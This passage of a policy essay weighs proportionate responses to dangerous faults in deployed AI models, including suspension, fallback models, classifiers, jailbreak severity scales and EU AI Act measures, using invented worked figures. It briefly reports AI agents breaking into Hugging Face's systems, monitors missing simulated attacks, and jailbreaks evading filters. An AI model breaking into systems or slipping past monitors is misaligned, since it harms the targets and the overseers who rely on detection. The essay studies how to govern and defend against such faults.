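If h is smaller than c, no suspension is worthwhile, however smoothly it goes. That was Anthropic's position in June, since weaker models that could do the same things stayed online. Suspension also prevents less harm if users move elsewhere. According to thezvi, Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter, said companies had begun signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and setting up open-weight models.

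An operator also loses money and customers whenever it stops its own model, so it has a motive to wait for more evidence. OpenAI made pausing the default after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. When its monitor raises an alarm about an agent, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and the company wants to fully automate shutdown in severe cases.

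Even with an emergency stop that takes seconds, a rule like this helps only if the monitor detects the problem. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Those attacks were designed to be hard to spot, and both models and monitors have changed since.

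## Choosing the least disruptive adequate response

An operator that discovers a dangerous fault can usually change its intervention over time. For example, it can suspend a model for a day, bring it back with a wide fallback, and drop the fallback once it has trained a better classifier. The operator is therefore choosing between sequences of interventions, and the choice depends on how long each intervention takes to deploy, how much harm it stops, and how much it disrupts legitimate users.

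### Two decision rules

Let H be the harm a fault would cause each day if nobody intervened, e the share of that harm an intervention prevents, and c the collateral harm the intervention causes each day. The residual harm from the fault is then (1 − e)H per day.

One rule caps the residual harm at a level R and picks the plan with the lowest collateral cost that stays within the cap:

minimise Σ c, subject to Σ (1 − e)H ≤ R,

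where Σ means adding up every day of the plan. The other rule has no cap. It minimises the sum of collateral cost and residual harm:

minimise Σ [c + (1 − e)H].

The cap rule puts the courts' necessity test into numbers, and the sum rule does the same for balancing.

The cap rule gives no credit for reducing harm that is already below the cap. If an operator tolerates 3,000 units of harm a month and a fault does 2,900, the rule favours doing nothing, even if a filter that hardly anyone would notice could prevent most of the harm. The sum rule would favour the filter. The cap rule can also require a very disruptive intervention to prevent a little more harm, because a plan that leaves harm slightly above the cap doesn't qualify.

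An operator can avoid the first problem by rejecting every plan that exceeds the cap and then choosing the remaining plan with the lowest sum. The second problem is partly intended, because a cap keeps a small convenience to millions of users from outweighing serious harm to a few people.

A cap has to be a quantity of risk, but developers often set limits on capabilities instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes the two in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). A risk threshold is an unacceptable level of risk expressed in numbers, such as the likelihood of an outcome. A capability threshold is a model ability that may be unacceptable without safeguards. Capabilities are easier to test, but an operator can't determine whether a fallback would leave too much risk just from knowing that a model has crossed a capability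 threshold.

### A worked example

Suppose a fault would do 100 units of harm a day for 30 days, and the operator can choose from three interventions. All the figures are invented.

| Intervention | Time to deploy | Harm stopped | Collateral cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | None | 100% | 1,000 |
| Fallback for the whole field | 1 day | 95% | 50 |
| Targeted classifier | 14 days | 99% | 5 |

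If the operator starts work on the fallback and the classifier together, the system has no protection on the first day, which results in 100 units of harm. For the next 13 days, the fallback lets through 5 units of harm and causes 50 units of disruption to users each day, which comes to 715. The classifier then runs for 16 days at 6 units a day, or 96, bringing the total to 911.

Waiting for the classifier without a fallback costs 1,496, because the harm goes unchecked for two weeks. Suspending the model for the whole month costs 30,000. The next table shows the same calculation for more dangerous faults.

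| Plan | H = 100 | H = 10,000 | H = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Classifier alone | 1,496 | 141,680 | 1,416,080 |
| Fallback, then classifier | **911** | 18,830 | 181,730 |
| One day of suspension, then fallback, then classifier | 1,811 | **9,830** | 82,730 |
| Suspension until the classifier is ready | 14,096 | 15,680 | 30,080 |
| Suspension throughout | 30,000 | 30,000 | **30,000** |

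If the unprotected model does 10,000 units of harm a day, that is ten times the daily loss from suspension, so the operator should suspend the model until the fallback is ready. At 100,000, the fallback lets through 5,000 units a day, five times the loss from suspension, so the suspension should last at least until the classifier is ready. After that, the two options are nearly equal, since using the classifier causes 1,005 units a day of harm and lost use, compared with 1,000 for suspension.

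Under the sum rule, the best plan changes at three levels of harm. Suspending on the first day is worthwhile once H exceeds 1,000. Suspension becomes better than the fallback once H exceeds 19,000, where 0.05H + 50 exceeds 1,000, and better than the classifier once H exceeds 99,500. The operator therefore needs a good idea of which range H is in, but not its exact value.

Even that may be unclear on the first day. Suppose the operator thinks H is either 100 or 10,000. A day of suspension is worthwhile if the chance of the higher figure is more than about 9%. Waiting for proof that the fault is serious would usually be a mistake here, provided the operator uses the day to investigate and lifts the suspension if the fault is minor.

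A cap on daily residual harm changes some of these answers. If the cap is 10 units, then at H = 100 the operator has to suspend the model on the first day, which raises the total from 911 to 1,811. At H = 10,000, even the classifier leaves 100 units a day, so the operator has to keep the model suspended throughout. Raising the cap to 100 units would allow suspension followed by the classifier, which would cut the total by about half.

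The example leaves out the one-off damage of an abrupt stop. At H = 10,000, the day of suspension saves 9,000 units compared with going straight to the fallback, so it remains the better choice unless stopping does more damage than that. The example also assumes that suspension stops all the harm. If attackers can switch to another model, e is lower for every intervention, and suspension loses the most because it is the most disruptive.

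### Published procedures

The procedures that researchers, companies and legislators have published are better at listing responses or grading danger than at connecting the two.

*Deployment corrections*, the 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, has the fullest list of responses. It groups them into restrictions on a model's users, frequency of use, capabilities and permitted uses, as well as shutdown. Frequency limits are useful when the harm depends on volume. A cap on prompts per hour can slow a disinformation campaign that needs thousands of outputs, but it does little to stop someone who needs one dangerous answer.

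The framework's four stages come from computer security. A developer prepares by modelling threats and setting triggers, monitors the model, carries out the correction, and then restores service and reviews what happened. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for faults that develop quickly, and human decisions for cases that need careful thought or that the preset thresholds miss.

Two invented cases illustrate the choice. In the first, a company raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical, and people use the agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, once it has identified the attackers and put more specific restrictions in place.

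In the second case, people use a leaked model to write attacks that get past another company's filters faster than that company can repair them. The company considers keeping its model online for approved customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Both responses are reasonable, but they depend on judgement about the particular threat, and O'Brien and colleagues leave each developer to set its own thresholds. The framework also doesn't apply to models with public weights, because the developer no longer controls access to them.

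The severity framework that Anthropic began in June 2026 with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners does the opposite job. It grades jailbreaks, and so far only those that help with cyberattacks. A fuller draft in July had four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
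- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find scores 0.

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: one output is dangerous enough by itself, no repair is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with others.

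The first criterion matters most in practice. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could produce everything Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5 in June, the jailbreak behind the suspension would be CJS-0. A company in such a dispute stands to benefit from a scale that works this way. Still, the criterion is sound, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere prevents little harm.

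Measuring against existing tools has a more serious weakness. If several companies release slightly more capable models in turn, each jailbreak may add little to what the previous model offered, while the total danger grows. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. An operator could report results against both the current baseline and a fixed one, such as the tools available on a stated date, which would show the accumulated change.

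Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a newer rating system in November, in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the proposal may be based on the same work.

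A severity grade is useful to an operator only if it is tied to a response. In June, Anthropic announced a response for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It said it would start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed the severity. This commits Anthropic to acting quickly but doesn't specify whether the mitigation would be a filter or a suspension.

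CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a Washington think tank, comes closer to connecting the two. It recommends that the US government judge a jailbreak by how many people can obtain it, how many kinds of request it works on, whether it works in long agentic tasks, and how dangerous the material it unlocks is. It also recommends a stronger and faster response as the risk rises. The responses range from patching the jailbreak, through correcting the safeguards more widely and then limiting access to people with verified identities, to cutting off public access. The order is sensible, but an official would still have to decide when to move from one step to the next.

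The worked example suggests how to fill that gap. Suppose CJS-1 corresponds to 100 units of harm a day and each level is ten times as serious as the one before. With the three interventions above, the sum rule gives these responses.

| Level | Assumed harm per day | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | 0 | No emergency intervention |
| CJS-1 | 100 | Fallback, then classifier |
| CJS-2 | 1,000 | The same, with one day of suspension breaking even |
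| CJS-3 | 10,000 | One day of suspension, then fallback, then classifier |
| CJS-4 | 100,000 | Suspension at least until the classifier is ready |

An operator would need its own figures and a separate table for each kind of fault, because it can't tell from a severity level which repairs will work. For example, if the fallback model had the same weakness, switching to it wouldn't help at any severity level.

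### Graded measures in the EU AI Act

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, contains graded measures for companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a company has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. Withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it away from those who already have it.

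The provider must also tell the distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The duty to correct depends on whether the system complies with the Act, not on how much harm it is doing. The words "as appropriate" leave the choice among the four measures to the provider, at least initially.

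Article 93 lets the European Commission choose how to respond to problems with general-purpose models, the category that includes Claude and GPT. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

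Article 93 of the EU AI Act lists the measures the Commission can request from mildest to harshest, but it doesn't require stronger evidence for the harsher ones. The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the Union. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own. The EU treaties still require the Commission to act proportionately, so it would have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough. But Article 93 doesn't specify how dangerous a model has to be before the Commission can ask for its withdrawal.

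### Objections to weighing harm against cost

Setting a cap on risk implies a judgment about how bad harm is relative to lost use, so a cap does not avoid the objection that nobody can put a value on a catastrophe. In the example, the cap of 10 units a day made the operator give up 1,000 units of use to prevent 100 units of harm, so the operator treated a unit of harm as at least ten times as bad as a unit of lost use. An operator that leaves a risky model running has also made such a judgment, even if it never wrote down a number.

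The sum rule at least shows what people disagree about. If a catastrophe counts as a billion units of harm, suspension is better than the fallback when the unchecked chance of catastrophe is above about one in 53,000 a day. No expert can reliably tell one in 50,000 from one in 500,000, so the calculation narrows the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

The objection to the sum rule therefore holds when the harm is extreme and its probability is mostly guesswork. In that case, a cap is a better guide, combined with a brief suspension while experts examine the fault. Setting the cap is still a value judgement, and a company that sets it alone decides how much danger other people must accept. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires public discussion and input from many groups.

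Critics can also say that "proportionality" gives operators an excuse to avoid shutdowns, which cost them revenue. O'Brien and colleagues list financial, legal and reputational reasons a developer might avoid withdrawing a model, and they worry that a company that does so will lose ground to less careful rivals. They note that Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many businesses could depend on either. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have built into their products would be much harder.

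The bias could be large. Suppose the operator in the example bears all of its customers' losses, because unhappy customers leave, but only a tenth of the harm to everyone else. It would prefer the fallback to suspension until H reached 190,000, ten times the 19,000 at which it should switch.

AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, seems to explain why some disclosure programmes are better than others. After the Fable suspension, Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. AI Frontiers would like a similar channel for biological, chemical and nuclear risks.

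This is a good argument against letting operators judge their own cases during an emergency. The best reply is to fix the cap and the triggers beforehand, as OpenAI has done for pausing suspicious agents, and to have outsiders check them, which takes most of the decision away from operators. A blanket preference for shutdown would also correct the bias, but it would cut off users who had no part in it.

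Regulators may have the opposite bias, because they get blamed for disasters but don't lose customers when a system is suspended. A regulator that counted all the harm but only a tenth of the disruption to users would prefer suspension to the fallback once H passed 1,900. For any fault with H between 1,900 and 190,000, this regulator and the operator above would disagree even if they accepted the same facts. The regulator would be wrong at 10,000, where the fallback is the better choice, and the operator would be wrong at 100,000, where suspension is better.

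Requiring regulators to give reasons would help control this bias. A regulator that orders a suspension should state the danger it wants to prevent, name a milder measure and explain why it would leave too much of that danger, and set a date for reviewing the order. CNAS proposes that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before the government decides how to respond. Testing takes time, though, so a regulator facing a possible catastrophe might reasonably suspend the system for a few days first and run the tests during the suspension.

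The last objection is that proportionate responses can cause problems as they accumulate. If each new jailbreak gets a narrow repair, after a year the operator has dozens of filters, exceptions and special rules that may all fail together. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% do. False positives can also add up. If each filter flags a different 1% of harmless requests, the three will block 3% of them.

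Layering safeguards generally helps. Anthropic says no single safeguard on Fable 5 is a perfect defence, but together they make the model very difficult to misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) still describes safeguards for advanced models as at an early stage, so nobody has long experience of how large collections of them fail. One warning comes from a case involving Anthropic's contractors, in which a single setting turned off both the blocking and the logging.

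This objection is correct if an operator judges each repair separately. Ten faults can each be just within the cap and together exceed it several times over. The operator should therefore apply the cap to the whole system, test the safeguards by attacking them all at once, and count the false positives they produce together. It should also treat a growing backlog of unrepaired jailbreaks as a reason for a blunter intervention, as the company in the second invented case did when it could no longer keep up.

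### What to prepare beforehand

On the first day of an emergency, an operator can use only the interventions it has already built. If the fallback in the example could start at once, then at H = 10,000 the operator would need no suspension, and the total would fall from 9,830 to 9,380. Training the classifier in seven days instead of 14 would reduce the total much more, to 6,715.

User verification makes a partial suspension possible. Suppose verified customers account for 60% of the value people get from the model and none of the harm. Suspending everyone else would then lose 400 units of value a day instead of 1,000. At H = 10,000, keeping this partial suspension until the classifier was ready would result in a total loss of 7,280, which is better than using the fallback. This advantage disappears if attackers can take over verified accounts, so the operator also needs strong login security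 and a way to remove one customer quickly.

An operator also needs separate switches for separate features, such as web access, image editing, code execution and fine-tuning by customers. If it can only turn off the whole model, a shutdown is the least restrictive measure available. Each switch has to cover every route to its feature, whereas X's first limit on Grok's image tools left some routes open.

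To roll back a model, the operator needs a recently tested earlier version with current safeguards attached, and enough computing capacity to run it. Staff should practise the change on live traffic, since even OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day. O'Brien and colleagues note that a developer may have to withdraw previous versions too if it can't tell whether they share the fault.

They also recommend writing these interventions into customer contracts and arranging substitutes in advance, especially for safety-critical users. A hospital that has agreed to a fallback and tested it loses less when the operator acts, which lowers c for the blunter measures. The operator should make one team responsible for the whole process and decide who can order a suspension at night.

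### What to do afterwards

In the original example, an operator that forgot to replace its fallback once the classifier was ready would lose an extra 49 units a day. Over the last 16 days, it would lose an extra 784 units, nearly doubling the total for the month.

With a set review date, the operator would catch this. The operator should also grade the fault again at the review, because it may have become less serious without any repair. For example, a jailbreak that finds the Log4Shell flaw would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale today.

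Whether an intervention ends when nobody completes its review should depend on the danger. A block that annoys many people and guards against modest harm should end automatically. An intervention against a potentially catastrophic fault should stay in place until somebody decides to lift it. The options O'Brien and colleagues list include a moratorium, under which a withdrawn model can't return until independent reviewers approve it.

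The operator should publish the share of harmless requests it blocks and the share of harmful requests it misses, before and after each change, so that outsiders can judge the outcome. It should use the same unit each time and report the most affected fields separately.

Outside tests can check part of this. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreaking techniques. The index makes it harder for a company to look safe by refusing everything, but it can't show how often real customers run into refusals, so it doesn't replace the operator's own figures.

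People who lose access need to be able to appeal to someone other than the original reviewer, and the more serious the loss, the sooner they need a decision. A two-week wait may be acceptable for a hobbyist but not for a company responding to a break-in. While the appeal is pending, the operator can often offer a less capable model instead of cutting off service entirely. The operator should also use successful appeals to correct the monitor, because a mistake that cut off one researcher will probably affect others in the same field.
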